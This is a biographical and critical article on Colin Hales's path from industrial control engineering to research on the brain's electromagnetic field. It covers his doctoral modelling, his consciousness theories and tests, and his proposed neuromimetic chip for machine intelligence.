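# Colin Hales: career and research from electrical engineering to consciousness studies

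## Engineering training, an industrial business and the move into research

Colin Hales is an Australian electrical engineer who studies the brain's electromagnetic field. Hales thinks this field may be what makes a brain conscious, though many neuroscientists treat it as a side effect of nerve signals. Hales hopes to build chips that produce a similar field, as a step towards intelligent machines. Research is Hales's second career, after about seventeen years running a business that supplied control systems to industry. The research led to Hales's current honorary fellowship at the University of Melbourne.

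A nerve cell, or neuron, takes in signals from other cells and passes on its own. A thin membrane surrounds it, and a small difference in electric charge between the inside and the outside creates a voltage across the membrane. Ion channels are protein pores in the membrane that let through ions, which are charged atoms such as sodium. When many channels open together, the voltage reverses for about a thousandth of a second. This opens the channels next door, which set off the next ones, and a pulse called the action potential, or spike, runs along the cell.

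An electromagnetic field is the electric and magnetic influence that charges and their motion exert through the space around them. Hales gave the philosopher Tam Hunt everyday examples in *Can computers ever be conscious?*, a 2025 podcast interview: the sparks in a child's hair at night, or two magnets that push each other apart with nothing visible between them. A spike involves moving charge, so every spike also makes a field. The fields from all the channels in a brain combine, reinforcing each other when they point the same way and cancelling when they are opposed. The field is very strong close to its source, and Hales puts it at about ten million volts per metre across a resting membrane, roughly three times what it takes to make air spark. The voltage is under a tenth of a volt, but the membrane is only a few millionths of a millimetre thick, and dividing the voltage by the thickness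 gives the large figure.

### Degrees and business, 1979 to 2000

Hales earned a bachelor's degree in electrical engineering at Monash University in Melbourne in 1979 and a master's in systems engineering at Brunel University in London in 1983. The master's was a coursework degree, with taught classes and no research thesis. Systems engineers get many parts, often from different suppliers, to work together. They specify what the whole system has to do, divide those tasks among the parts, decide how the parts connect, and test the result.

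These dates come from a short CV on Hales's author page at The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public. Hales is also the source for nearly everything on record about the early career. The only outside check is the University of Melbourne's staff page, *Dr Colin Hales*, which lists the same degrees from the same universities: a bachelor's with honours from Monash, a coursework master's from Brunel and a research doctorate from Melbourne. It doesn't give dates or subjects, so Hales is the only source for those.

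The first degree bears on the later research because electrical engineers learn two ways to describe a circuit. A circuit diagram reduces each component to a symbol with a number attached and leaves out its shape and position, which engineers call a lumped-element model. Maxwell's equations, the more fundamental nineteenth-century laws, relate the electromagnetic field at every point in space to the density of charge and current. The circuit model is a simplification that works very well for most purposes. Hales told Hunt that neuroscience adopted the same simplification in 1952, when Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley described the nerve membrane as an equivalent circuit, and that the electromagnetic field then disappeared from the subject for three generations. Hales calls the 1952 work "breathtaking science" and blames what came after on recruitment, since most people who go into biology are,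 in Hales's view, "math and physics shy".

That last remark is hard to check and probably a bit unfair, since neuroscientists record the brain's field every day with electrodes on the scalp. But they could record the field and still think it does nothing, and Hales's complaint is about that view.

From 1983 to 2000, according to the CV, Hales "developed and ran a business delivering customised industrial control systems". The CV does not name the firm. A control system keeps an industrial process at the values its operators choose. For example, if a tank of liquid has to stay at 80 degrees, a sensor measures the temperature and a controller (usually a small, rugged computer) compares the reading with the target. If the tank is too cool, the controller opens a steam valve a little, and the loop repeats a moment later. A large plant may run hundreds of these loops, along with logic that starts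 machines in the right order and shuts them down when something fails.

Control systems are customised because no two plants are alike. *Control Systems Engineering and Design*, a sales page from SAGE Automation, a present-day Australian company in the same trade, gives an idea of what a job involves. Engineers analyse the customer's process, choose suitable hardware and software, design the network that links the parts, and see the project through to commissioning, when the finished system starts up on site. There is no record of how much of this range Hales's firm covered.

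In 2002, a Colin Hales posted to the Extropians list, an email forum for enthusiasts of radical future technology. The name, interests and Australian setting match, so this is very likely the same person, though nothing in the posts confirms it. In *RE: Electric Minds* (May 2002), Hales recalled working on an aluminium potline, a row of electrolytic cells in which an enormous current separates the metal from its ore. The potline had more than 400 cells, each carrying hundreds of thousands of amps, and their magnetic field stopped Hales's watch and could erase floppy disks metres away. Hales had also run several software teams, and joked in *RE: rambling question on AI* (January 2002) that the experience had been "aversion therapy".

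### The turn to machine intelligence

An interest in artificial intelligence drew Hales out of industry. Hales told Hunt that it all began with "a passion in my life for machine intelligence", and became interested in the brain as the only working example of intelligence. The goal was what researchers now call artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to learn and solve problems across the range that people can.

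Hales wrote the 2002 posts near the start of this project, so unlike the interview they are not a retrospective account. In January Hales was already referring to "my own AI quest" and wanted an investor for it. The terms were A$300,000 a year for two years, with a defined goal but no promises, monthly progress reports, and talks on an extension after the first year. Hales did not expect to find anyone ("dream on, Colin"), because the project needed neurophysiology, automation engineering, mathematics, computer science, electrical engineering, psychology and philosophy, and a venture capitalist who expects revenue within six months would not fund work that broad.

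Hales also thought that investors were wrong to treat AI as a software job. In Hales's view, giving it to computer scientists alone was like asking carpenters to build a communications satellite. They would make it out of wood and respond to every difficulty by bringing in more carpenters. Hales would have treated the programming as one of several components and put it out to tender against a detailed specification. This is how a contractor thinks, and seventeen years of control projects may well have contributed to it.

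Hales did not doubt at this stage that a machine could be intelligent. When the virtual-reality pioneer Jaron Lanier questioned how far computers could go, Hales said in *Jaron Lanier Got Up My Shnoz on AI* (January 2002) that he was "a bit mystified". Some months later, a television guest called AI a colossal failure. Hales replied in *RE: Nightline comments on AI* (2002) that the field was going through ordinary trial and error, that the lack of success so far did not prove it would never come, and that people might have said the same to Thomas Edison about the light bulb.

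Hales also looked for like-minded people. *RE: the exciting and dismal life of Hugo de Garis* (August 2002) mentions an exchange of emails, mostly about safety and ethics, with de Garis, an AI researcher who expected humanity to split over whether to build vastly superior machines. Hales kept a private list of eight "mindsmiths", people seriously trying to build a mind, which included de Garis and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Hales had reservations about de Garis's method, which was to let an evolutionary process optimise a large, shapeless mass of artificial neurons. A brain has structure before it learns anything, and Hales suspected that more could be learned about that structure from embryology than from blind optimisation.

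### How consciousness came in

Consciousness came into Hales's work as an engineering requirement. He usually calls it the first-person perspective, meaning subjective experience, or what it is like to be a particular system. Seeing red and feeling sad are examples, whereas a thermostat presumably has no first-person perspective.

Hales told Hunt that he defines intelligence as the ability to acquire a new capability on one's own. By that definition, a machine that performs brilliantly at what it already knows has not shown intelligence until it can handle something new. Hales holds that every kind of AI since the 1950s has failed to do this, and that animals can do it because experience grounds them in the outside world. If so, a machine with no experience would have a permanent gap in its behaviour, and anyone who wants AGI has to deal with consciousness.

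A reader could accept the definition and still doubt that it extends from animals to machines. Even if evolution used experience to let animals cope with surprises, something else might do the same job. The neuroscientists Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch think a machine might reach human-level intelligence without being conscious at all. Hales expects this to turn out to be "rubbish" but agrees that argument alone will not settle the question, which requires building a machine that has the brain's physics and comparing its behaviour with that of a computer doing the same job. His fuller case against computer-based AGI grew out of this line of thought.

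By 2002 Hales had decided that machines need consciousness, but rejected a theory that the conscious mind is an electromagnetic field. The *Electric Minds* post, a reply to a news item about the theory, called the idea "a furphy from the desperate" (a furphy is Australian slang for a baseless rumour). Hales wrote that people wanted magic to explain something that mystified them, and that consciousness would turn out to be pretty ordinary once somebody understood it. Hales allowed the field at most a modest part in learning, by nudging ions around the synapses, the junctions where one nerve cell passes signals to another.

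Hales's evidence came from the smelter and the hospital MRI scanner. In the smelter, a field strong enough to stop a watch "did nothing to my head". The scanner surrounds the head with a powerful magnetic field. Hales reasoned that if the mind were a field, switching the scanner's field on or off should scramble it, or at least produce something that patients would report.

The smelter is weak evidence. Smelting cells run on direct current, so their magnetic field is strong but steady, and a steady magnetic field exerts a force only on moving charges. Ions in tissue drift slowly, so the force on them is small. The brain's own field, which varies quickly from place to place, could continue more or less undisturbed with the outside field added to it. The scanner argument is stronger because a changing magnetic field induces electric fields in tissue, and anyone who places the mind in the brain's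 field needs to answer that argument.

In January of that year, Hales had also compared studying brain tissue as a route to AI with trying to debug a word processor by looking at the computer's silicon. The comparison makes sense only if the mind is something like software, for which the physical material hardly matters. Hales wanted to build an intelligent machine from the beginning and already suspected that programmers could not do it alone, but only later came to believe that the material matters more than anything else, the conviction that now defines the work.

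This may help with a small disagreement over dates. The CV at The Conversation gives "2000++" for the start of private research and then the doctorate, but in 2025 Hales told Hunt of doing this research for 22 years, which puts its start at about 2003. Possibly the earlier date marks the start of work on machine intelligence and the later one the turn to the brain's physics, which would fit the posts, or Hales may have been speaking loosely. The end of the business is also slightly unclear. The CV has it ending two years before the January 2002 post, but that post closes with its writer going back to "cash cow construction", which sounds like paid work, or building something to pay for the research.

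The private study led to a doctorate in the University of Melbourne's department of electrical and electronic engineering. Hales's thesis, *The electric field system of an excitable cell*, examined where the brain's field comes from. His CV gives 2012 as the year he completed the doctorate, and a library catalogue lists the thesis under 2011.

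## Doctoral and later research on the brain's electromagnetic field

Neuroscientists record the brain's field from outside the head, with electrodes on the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG) or with magnetic sensors (magnetoencephalography, or MEG). But a scalp electrode picks up the combined effect of a huge number of cells, and many different arrangements of current inside the head could give the same reading. In his thesis, Hales asked which microscopic events produce the field, a question he described as long "underdetermined".

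When a neuron fires, charge moves through the membrane, along the inside of the cell, and through the salty fluid between cells. Hales argued that the current through the membrane is the main source of the brain's electromagnetic field.

### Ion channels as tiny wires

While an ion channel is open, ions stream through a pore only a few nanometres long. Hales treats this stream as a filament of current, like a very short copper wire. One channel contributes very little to the field, but during a spike many neighbouring channels open at nearly the same moment, all pointing straight across the membrane. Hales and Pockett (2014) write in *The relationship between local field potentials (LFPs) and the electromagnetic fields* that the ions in the fluid on either side move about 10,000 times more slowly and in every direction, so they add little except noise.

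Fields add as vectors, so the total depends on their directions as well as their strengths. Hales told Hunt that they don't add up "like the bill for your groceries", and compared them to the wind felt on a moving sailing boat, which combines the true wind with the effect of the boat's motion. If one cell produces a field of 3 units at some point and another produces 4, the total is 7 when the fields point the same way, 1 when they point in opposite directions, and 5 when they are at right angles, by Pythagoras. Ten thousand equal channels that all point the same way give 10,000 times the field of one channel. If they pointed at random, most of the contributions would cancel, and the total would typically be about 100 times the field of one (the square root of 10,000).

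The field of ten million volts per metre across a resting membrane is its voltage, about 70 millivolts, divided by its thickness, about 7 nanometres. Hales and Pockett use 65 millivolts and 5 nanometres, which gives 13 million, slightly above the range of one to ten million that they quote, so these figures are accurate only to an order of magnitude. Very little of this field extends outside the membrane, which works like a capacitor, with a layer of charge on each side whose fields nearly cancel outside. The thesis is about the field that reaches other cells when channels open and disturb these layers.

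To calculate this, Hales started from the equations of volume conduction, which describe how current spreads through a three-dimensional conductor such as tissue. In the textbook version, a point that releases a current *I* into a medium of conductivity *σ* produces a voltage of *I*/(4π*σr*) at distance *r*. An ion channel takes in current at one end and releases it at the other, so it contributes two such terms with opposite signs. These almost cancel, leaving the voltage of a dipole, a close pair of opposite sources, which falls with the square of the distance. The usual equations average over large pieces of tissue, so they don't distinguish individual sources. Hales therefore built a "bridging form" that represents separate patches of membrane and which patches are active together.

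*The electric field system of a macular ion channel plaque* (Hales, Grayden and Quiney, 2011), a four-page paper for an engineering conference in Boston, models the smallest case in print, a single dense cluster of ion channels on the receiving side of a synapse. "Not surprisingly", they wrote, the cluster behaves as a pulsing dipole. They acknowledged an "extreme material abstraction", since they represented the channels as current filaments, and offered the result as a component for models of whole neurons. Hales and colleagues had a computing grant from a Victorian state programme for the life sciences, and support from NICTA, then Australia's national research centre for information technology.

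Hales simulated a whole neuron using a pyramidal cell, a large, branching type common in the brain's cortex and hippocampus. As a spike travels through such a cell, one patch of membrane after another switches on, and the model adds up their dipoles. The total was a faint field that extended well outside the cell and had a complicated shape that changed as the spike moved. In *The origins of the brain's endogenous electromagnetic field*, which he called "essentially my PhD outcome", Hales (2014) compared the field to the sweeping beam of a lighthouse that "illuminates" neighbouring cells at distances of millimetres.

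Hales computed all of this and did not measure such a beam in tissue. The simulation shows only what field these currents would produce if the equations and the model cell are right. He is fairly careful in the thesis, calling the result "highly suggestive" of a way for cells to regulate one another. Other writers have been less careful. *The contribution of coherence field theory to a model of consciousness* (2023), for example, takes the comparison with a copper wire too literally and says Hales's ions flow at 90% of the speed of light. The comparison concerns the shape of the field. Ions can't travel at anything like that speed, though a disturbance in the field can.

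### What an electrode can measure

After his doctorate, Hales stayed at the university as a researcher in its Centre for Neural Engineering, according to his profile at The Conversation. During this period he worked with Susan Pockett of the University of Auckland, who already had an electromagnetic theory of consciousness. In *The Electromagnetic Field Theory of Consciousness*, Pockett (2012) proposed that conscious experiences are identical with certain patterns in the brain's electromagnetic field, and tried to work out what distinguishes those patterns from nonconscious ones.

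Hales and Pockett's joint article is about a laboratory measurement, the local field potential, rather than consciousness. A local field potential is the voltage between an electrode inside the brain and a reference electrode elsewhere. Neuroscientists have recorded it since the 1940s, and people who design brain implants try to manipulate it. Hales and Pockett think these designers do so without knowing what it is, and compare this to "pulling unmarked levers". The electrode is enormous compared with the fine structure of the surrounding tissue, which it tears on its way in, and it causes inflammation. The voltage it records is an average over the space around its tip and the time between samples.

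They also argue that even a perfect voltage reading would not reveal the field, because infinitely many fields can give the same voltage, just as someone 20 metres above the ground could be on a balcony or up a tree. This is right for a single electrode, since the electric field depends on how steeply the voltage changes from place to place, which cannot be worked out from one reading. But they make the claim about voltage in general, where it is weaker. The full electric field is **E** = −∇*Φ* − ∂**A**/∂*t*, where *Φ* is the voltage at each point, ∇*Φ* is its slope, and **A** is a second quantity tied to the magnetic field. Brain signals change so slowly that the second term is tiny, so a complete map of the voltage would give the electric field, though not the magnetic one. Nobody can make such a map at the scale of a membrane, however, so the objection still holds in practice.

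The more doubtful claim in the article is that the field reaches other cells by "line of sight". The fluid around cells is salt water, and its mobile ions gather round any stray charge and cancel its field within about a nanometre. On the standard view, a distant cell is affected by the voltage that accompanies currents in the fluid, not by a field arriving directly from the source. Hales and Pockett accept that tissue is electrically neutral on larger scales, but reply that this neutrality fails right beside the membrane, where the field originates. They say a future mathematical treatment should join the two regimes but don't provide one. Hales's simulations started from volume conduction, which is part of the standard view, so the line-of-sight claim looks partly like an interpretation of the simulation results.

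### Whether the field affects other cells

In ephaptic coupling, one nerve cell influences another through electric fields, without a synapse. Hales needs something like it, because a field that never affects neurons could not affect behaviour.

The idea is much older than Hales's work. Hunt and MacIver (2026), in *A historical review of ephaptic field research*, trace it to experiments of the 1930s and 1940s in which activity in one nerve fibre affected the fibre beside it. In 1951 the psychologist Karl Lashley and colleagues put gold foil and metal pins into the visual cortex of monkeys, on the assumption that metal would short-circuit any field that vision depended on. The monkeys' vision was not impaired, and most neuroscientists lost interest in fields for decades. Hunt and MacIver argue that the field pervades the whole tissue, so a little metal near the surface would not remove it.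 Hunt discloses in the review that he is a long-standing collaborator of Hales.

Lashley's reasoning resembles the argument Hales had used in 2002, when he pointed out that an MRI scanner does not scramble the mind. The later work suggests that the scanner's fields may be too weak to do so. Its switching magnets induce at most a few volts per metre in the body, around a millionth of the field across a membrane, so a mind that depended on the membrane's own field could be unaffected. But the fields neurons impose on one another are also only a few volts per metre, so by the same reasoning they would seem too weak to matter. The scanner's effect may instead be limited by how fast its fields change. Hunt and MacIver report that neurons follow outside fields most strongly when these vary fewer than eight times a second, and a scanner's fields switch roughly a hundred times faster.

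The best-known modern evidence came in 2019 from Dominique Durand's laboratory at Case Western Reserve University in Ohio. *Are the Brain’s Electromagnetic Fields the Seat of Consciousness?*, in the magazine Nautilus, describes how the team studied hippocampal tissue from dead mice, in which slow waves of activity pass less than once a second. The researchers cut the tissue so that no synapse connected the two sides. The waves still crossed, over gaps of up to 400 microns (0.4 millimetres) according to Hunt and MacIver.

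*Subthreshold Oscillating Waves in Neural Tissue Propagate by Volume Conduction* extended the finding to faster rhythms. The researchers used a laser to start waves of 5, 10, 20 and 50 cycles a second at one end of a hippocampal slice, cut the slice through, and recorded on both sides of the cut. In six slices the waves crossed the cut, travelling at about 0.1 metres per second whatever their frequency. This is slower than walking pace, whereas supporters of field theories often stress speed. Hunt and MacIver, for example, cite a calculation that ephaptic effects can travel up to 5,000 times faster than synaptic ones. The field itself crosses tissue almost instantly, but the wave is presumably slow because each group of cells has to respond before it can pass anything on.

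The effect of a field this size in a working brain is less certain. *The goo that binds us* (2026) puts the brain's own fields at 1 to 5 volts per metre and reports models in which they shift the timing of spikes by 1 to 3 milliseconds. A field of one volt per metre produces a difference of one millivolt between the ends of a cell one millimetre long. A resting neuron typically has to gain at least 15 millivolts before it fires, so the field will rarely trigger one, but it could hurry or delay a neuron that is already about to fire. *Computing with electromagnetic fields rather than binary digits* argues for a field theory of consciousness but accepts that most of the brain's processing goes through synapses and that the field matters mainly for neurons close to firing.

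The hippocampus is also a favourable place to look because its large cells stand side by side in layers and fire together in these slow waves, so their fields add. Kitchener and Hales (2022), in *What Neuroscientists Think, and Don’t Think, About Consciousness*, note that layers are common throughout the brain and spinal cord, and conclude that fields could act over considerable distances elsewhere too. That is possible, but neurons in an awake cortex fire much less in unison than neurons in a slow wave. *The physiology of interoception and its adaptive role in consciousness* (2025) says that experimenters have demonstrated ephaptic coupling in living animals as well as in slices, and places it in regions where the cells are densely packed or lack the fatty insulation that covers many nerve fibres. *Extracellular stimulation and ephaptic coupling of neurons* (2026) still describes a lengthy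 debate over whether the effect matters in a working body. The effect should be strongest in very narrow gaps between cells, where measurement is hardest, so researchers have relied on computer models, often without an experiment to check them, and the same criticism applies to Hales's simulation.

The experiments remove one objection to Hales, that the brain's field is too weak to have any effect. They do not test the account of where the field comes from, since a wave could cross a cut equally well through ordinary currents in the fluid. They also give no direct support to a link between the field and consciousness, because the field acts on cells even in a slice of hippocampus from a dead mouse, which is presumably not conscious.

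### The link to consciousness

Hales made that link in the long 2014 article, published in a special issue of the *Journal of Integrative Neuroscience* on the "hard problem", the question of why any physical process should come with experience. A version appeared as a chapter, *The origins of the brain's endogenous electromagnetic field* (Hales, 2017), in the book *Biophysics of Consciousness*. Hales was now defending a field theory of mind, twelve years after calling the idea a baseless rumour.

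Hales also goes beyond the simulation and proposes dividing the field around the membrane into two aspects. An outside observer finds the familiar electric and magnetic field, while from inside there are "qualeons", Hales's name for composites of virtual bosons. Bosons are the class of particle that includes the photon, which carries the electromagnetic force, and physicists use virtual ones to describe how charges push and pull on each other. According to Hales, a qualeon is visible only by "being" the field, so nobody can observe it from outside. A perception, such as the visual scene in front of a person, would consist of many qualeons acting together.

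This would explain why instruments detect voltages in a brain but never redness. It also makes the idea very hard to test, because electrode readings would be the same whether or not qualeons exist. Even confirming every number in the simulation would not show whether they do. The term "electromagnetic correlates of consciousness", which Tam Hunt and a co-author credit in *Fields or firings?* to Hales's 2014 work, is more modest. It refers to patterns in the field that reliably accompany experience, which experimenters can look for without deciding what experience is.

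In *Conscious simultaneity with continuous motion* (2026), John Sanfey, an independent researcher in London with a rival electromagnetic theory, criticises Hales's theory on other grounds. He credits Hales with avoiding the assumption that all matter has a little experience, which most field theories need to account for experience. But he objects that Hales's boson composites, which he calls condensates, are local, short-lived and uncoordinated, and that Hales never specifies what they do with information. He therefore calls their contribution to human awareness "ill-defined".

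The word "uncoordinated" seems unfair, because the whole model depends on channels acting in step. The complaint about information is stronger. A theory like this ought to specify which field pattern goes with seeing red and which with feeling sad, and why the two could not be swapped. Hales does not appear to have answered Sanfey in print, but had already conceded much of this point. Kitchener and Hales wrote in 2022 that physics cannot yet explain which patterns produce which experiences, or where the field gets its capacity for experience. They proposed that physicists and neuroscientists work on this together, and Hales developed the proposal with Marissa Ericson the same year. Hales's other approach is to build a chip that produces the same kind of field and see how it behaves.

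## Writings on machine intelligence and the proposed brain-like chip

The question behind the chip is how anyone could tell whether a machine has a mind. Hales had been writing about this since at least 2009, and his answer was to see whether the machine can do science.

### The machine as scientist

Hales (2009) proposed a test for "P-consciousness" (phenomenal consciousness, or the first-person perspective) in *The Open Artificial Intelligence Journal*. He announced the paper on an email forum in *A scientifically sound, objective test for consciousness*, where he admitted that the test was "not easy or cheap" but said it would work on people as well as machines. Scientists depend on conscious observation for everything they find out, so in Hales's view anyone who rejects the test has to deny that scientists are conscious.

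A footnote in the paper treats the brain's electrodynamics as identical with a scientist's "cognitive states", so Hales seems to have accepted the field theory within seven years of rejecting it.

Hales returned to testing in *The well-tested young scientist* (2010), a five-page article in the *International Journal of Machine Consciousness*. Its references include two surveys of the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The title suggests a test for scientists instead. In the same issue, the AI researcher Aaron Sloman, who had earlier published *The Well-Designed Young Mathematician*, responds at length to commentaries. Hales's article was probably one of those commentaries and its title a play on Sloman's.

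In his next article, *On the status of computationalism as a law of nature* (2011), Hales gave three arguments meant to refute computationalism, the view that thinking is computation, so that a suitably programmed computer could think. He imagined an artificial scientist that runs on a computer and asked whether it could do original science on the unknown, as people do.

In his first argument, Hales claimed that a programmer can simulate a scientist only by already knowing everything, which would make the simulation useless. This seems wrong for any program that learns. The programmer has to supply a way of learning, not the results, and chess programs routinely beat the people who write them.

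Hales put most weight on the second argument, that the artificial scientist could never propose or debate computationalism as a law of nature. Human scientists can, and he thought one certain difference between the two was enough to make the general claim false. This argument is weaker now that any current chatbot will propose computationalism and argue for or against it. Hales could reply that the chatbot only rearranges what people have written, but then the difference would no longer be in scientific behaviour, which was supposed to be his benchmark.

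In the third argument, the artificial scientist studies itself and human beings to find the law of nature that produces them. Hales expected it to fail with liars, who don't behave like a formal system. But he accepted that a machine passing this test would be evidence for computationalism, and noted that the test would work on a machine of any design. This is hard to reconcile with the second argument, which was meant to settle the matter without a test. Hales kept only the test in his later work.

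### Fire, flight and the case for testing

Hales presented these ideas to the public in two 2012 articles for The Conversation. *Learning experience* (Hales, 2012), published in May, reviewed twenty years of research on the correlates of consciousness, in which scientists record from neurons while a subject reports an experience and look for recurring patterns. Hales credited this work with locating the physics of experience inside the skull, rather than in the spinal cord or the large nervous system of the gut, but complained that it had given engineers nothing they could build from. He hoped to teach a short university course called "Consciousness for Engineers and Scientists".

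In June, Hales (2012) made the main argument in *The modern phlogiston*, which compares AI research to chemistry before Antoine Lavoisier. Chemists then believed that burning things gave off a substance called phlogiston, until Lavoisier showed that burning is a reaction with oxygen. Hales thinks AI researchers hold a similar false belief, that a good enough simulation of intelligence will be intelligent. A trainee pilot who flies from Melbourne to London in a simulator is still in Melbourne afterwards, and a computer that runs a model of fire doesn't burst into flames. In his view, AI researchers have spent sixty years building better simulations without understanding why these don't produce intelligence.

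The argument is that a model of a thing, however accurate, is not the thing itself. A computer running a model of a brain still has the physics of a computer (transistors switching on and off), so nobody should assume that it can do everything the brain does. To find out, somebody has to build a machine with the brain's physics and compare it with the computer. This conclusion is weaker than the one from 2011, but better, because it leaves open the possibility that the computer will be just as good.

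Computationalists usually reply that a mind may not be like a fire. The philosopher David Chalmers gives the best-known version of this reply in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (2012), written in 1993. In the abstract, quoted in the web post *Chalmers on Computation*, he calls mentality "an organizational invariant", meaning that it depends on the pattern in which a system's parts affect one another, and stays the same if parts made of other materials keep up that pattern. Fire isn't an organizational invariant, because it needs fuel and oxygen, but addition is, so a computer simulating a pocket calculator produces real sums.

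The dispute is over whether intelligence is more like fire, which a computer can only simulate, or addition, which it can actually perform. Hales defines intelligence as the ability to acquire a new capability. This definition concerns what a system can do, so it makes intelligence more like addition. Experience could still be more like fire, in which case Hales's argument depends on his further claim that a system without experience will always have a gap in its behaviour.

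Hales could also object that most brain models get the pattern wrong. If neurons influence each other through fields, a model with only synapses leaves out some of the causes. That is a fair criticism of those models, but it can equally be a reason to add the field to them, and Hales had already computed the field of a neuron for his thesis.

Hales's comparison with flight also has a problem. He likes the example of the Wright brothers because they flew first and left the detailed physics for later, but they still had to decide which parts of a bird mattered. They kept the lift and left out the flapping and feathers. Hales has to make the same decision about the brain, and he is betting that its electromagnetic field is the part that matters.

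### Dual-aspect science

In *The Revolutions of Scientific Structure* (2014), Hales explains why he left industry. The machines he automated could not cope with anything new, and customers had to pay experts to keep the machines useful. "I ran a business based on those inadequacies," he wrote. Even the simplest animals with a nervous system handled surprises far better than the machines did.

A human-level AGI could do anything a person can, so it could do science. Hales thought this made a good target for an engineer, because scientists always work on the unknown and leave a new law of nature as evidence of success. He therefore looked for a scientific account of how scientists behave, which he could build into a machine, and found that nobody had written one. Scientists learn by imitating their supervisors, as he had just done. He also found that scientific laws describe what an observer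 will see but never explain how an observer comes to exist.

His remedy is "dual-aspect science". Science at present has a single aspect, which describes how the world appears and predicts what observers will see next. Hales wants scientists to use a second kind of law alongside it, about whatever underlies the appearances, which would explain why a brain can observe anything. The book's title reverses that of Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, the 1962 history of how one scientific framework replaces another. Hales applies Kuhn's ideas to scientific behaviour itself and predicts a second and final revolution in it. The first, which he traces tentatively to the ancient Greeks, made observation the basis of science but left out the observer.

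Hales calls the present situation a logical inconsistency, since neuroscientists rely on conscious observation to explain consciousness. It's not clear that this is a contradiction, since eye doctors use their eyes to examine eyes and learn a great deal. Hales could correctly answer that they learn how eyes work and not why seeing feels like anything, but the second question is the hard problem, and a new framework does not solve it. He acknowledges that the book does not explain consciousness and offers only a kind of science in which he thinks an explanation would be possible. The qualeons he proposed the same year, which exist only from the inside of a field, look like an early attempt at the second aspect.

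He also wrote that he didn't need anyone's agreement to get on with building. At the time, "a supercomputer or two" was "choking on my simulations", and he was making prototypes for what he then called a new kind of neuromorphic chip.

### How the proposed chip differs from a neuromorphic chip

Hales later stopped calling his proposed chip "neuromorphic", because the word describes chips whose circuits run a model of nerve cells. Stanford University's *Our Technology* describes one such design. In a real membrane, the fraction of ion channels that open follows an S-shaped curve as the voltage changes, and the time they take follows a bell-shaped one. The Stanford engineers found that as few as eight transistors could reproduce both curves, so one chip could model millions of separate groups of channels. They call the result "a physical realization of a neural model".

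Hales objects that a chip that only models neurons doesn't produce the field that a membrane would, even if its transistors follow the right curves. In a 2020 preprint, *The Model-less Neuromimetic Chip and its Normalization of Neuroscience and Artificial Intelligence*, he proposed an alternative. A neuromimetic chip would reproduce the brain's signalling physics itself, with no model or software, and Hales describes it as inorganic brain tissue. A large enough one should give off signals like those that EEG and MEG pick up from a head, which anyone with the right sensors could check.

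In *Neuromorphic Chips*, Hales (2022) described the hardware on the email list where he had asked for an investor twenty years earlier. The basic unit is a patch of artificial membrane with an artificial ion channel in the middle. When the channel opens, a burst of current should cross the patch and change the electromagnetic field, as in a real membrane. The patch can use electrons where the brain uses ions, since Maxwell's equations hold whatever carries the charge. Hales would place many patches within reach of each other's fields, so that activity in one could speed up or delay activity in its neighbours. He wrote that fields placed inside each other in this way "compute cognition".

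Nobody has shown that last step. The chip is also less "model-less" than the preprint's title suggests. Hales based its design on a computational study, and the design replaces salt water and proteins with solid materials. The judgement that the brain's chemistry can be left out but the field must be kept is itself a model of how the brain works. This would matter if the chip failed, because nobody could tell whether Hales had copied the wrong physics, built the chip badly, or been wrong about computers.

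Matt Mahoney, a programmer known for his work on data compression, objected within days of Hales announcing the preprint on the AGI mailing list in December 2020. He summarised Hales's position as the claim that the secret of AGI was to reproduce the electromagnetic noise of neurons, and said Hales had given no experimental evidence for it. Calling the field noise implies that it does nothing, which the experiments on cut brain tissue make doubtful. But Mahoney was right about the evidence, since the preprint describes the first prototype results as expected "over the coming years". Another member of the list suggested that all of Hales's arguments rested on the claim that algorithms cannot achieve cognition. Hales replied that the paper was about how to run a fair test, and that it did not rule out a computer matching the brain. His reply is a reasonable defence of the test, but it gives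 no reason to expect the chip to outperform a computer.

### The prototype

By August 2022 Hales was building a patch of membrane at more than 50,000 times life size, with "one big ugly 'ion channel'" in it, and calibrating the equipment that would position the sensors. He expected the argument over computers to end that year. In a message announcing Hales and Ericson (2022), *Electromagnetism's Bridge Across the Explanatory Gap*, which briefly describes the chip, he wrote with equal confidence that the device he was building at the University of Melbourne was "AGI because it can't be anything else". Ten years earlier he had been more careful, planning to build the tissue first and then find out whether it worked.

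When Hales spoke to Hunt in 2025, he had an early prototype on his bench, a piece of membrane made of copper and plastic at 20,000 times life size. Getting to that stage had taken two years. He and his colleague Peter Kitchener had left out the ion-channel assembly so that they could measure two simpler things: how much charge the plates hold per volt and how much leaks through the plastic. Without a channel, the piece is a flat capacitor. It can hold a steady field like that of a resting membrane, but it cannot produce the bursts of current that, in Hales's account, generate the brain's signals.

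In Hales's model, at 20,000 times life size, a membrane 7 nanometres thick becomes 0.14 millimetres thick, if the thickness is to scale. A neuron's 70 millivolts across that distance would give a field of only 500 volts per metre, compared with ten million in the real membrane. Hales would need about 1,400 volts to match the real field. However, the shape of a slowly changing field stays the same when everything grows in proportion, provided the materials behave alike. A large model is therefore a sensible way to check the field's shape, but it doesn't show whether anyone can make the part small enough to be useful.

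The plan is to shrink the patches, pack billions of them into a three-dimensional chip using standard silicon manufacturing methods, and put the chips in robots. Hunt asked Hales to imagine early commercial versions in five years. Hales said this assumed enough money and was "never going to happen". He called consciousness "a showstopper funding-wise", and said he and Kitchener describe their goal as robots with inorganic brain tissue and make no claims about what the robots would feel. Hunt pointed out that much of Hales's writing is about that question. Hales agreed, and said nobody can build an intelligent machine without dealing with it.

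Hales admits that building the chip raises an ethical problem. It might be wrong to build a chip that could feel pain, but in his view the only way to find out whether it can is to build it. He compared this with the atomic bomb, where scientists also had to go ahead to learn whether they should have, though he thinks his own experiment is easier to control.

No published result from the chip is on record. In May 2026, the University of Melbourne's staff page listed no projects for Hales, and the latest work it highlighted was from 2022. The page shows only a selection of his publications and omits the preprint, so it is weak evidence about the current state of the lab work.

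### Hales on current AI

Hales told Hunt in 2025 that the amount of intelligence in AI was "numerically zero". He regards intelligence as the ability to acquire a new capability unaided, and he meant that no AI system could do this, not that AI systems were useless.

An AI system that proved a long-open mathematical conjecture would be hard to reconcile with that score of zero. The proof could not have been in its training data, because nobody had found it yet. Hales could still object that the system did not acquire the ability unaided, since people trained it and chose what it worked on. That objection has some force, but help comes in degrees, so it would not justify a zero. Such a proof would also come close to what Hales's 2011 exam required, which was original work on something unknown, although a theorem is not a law of nature and can be found without observing the world.

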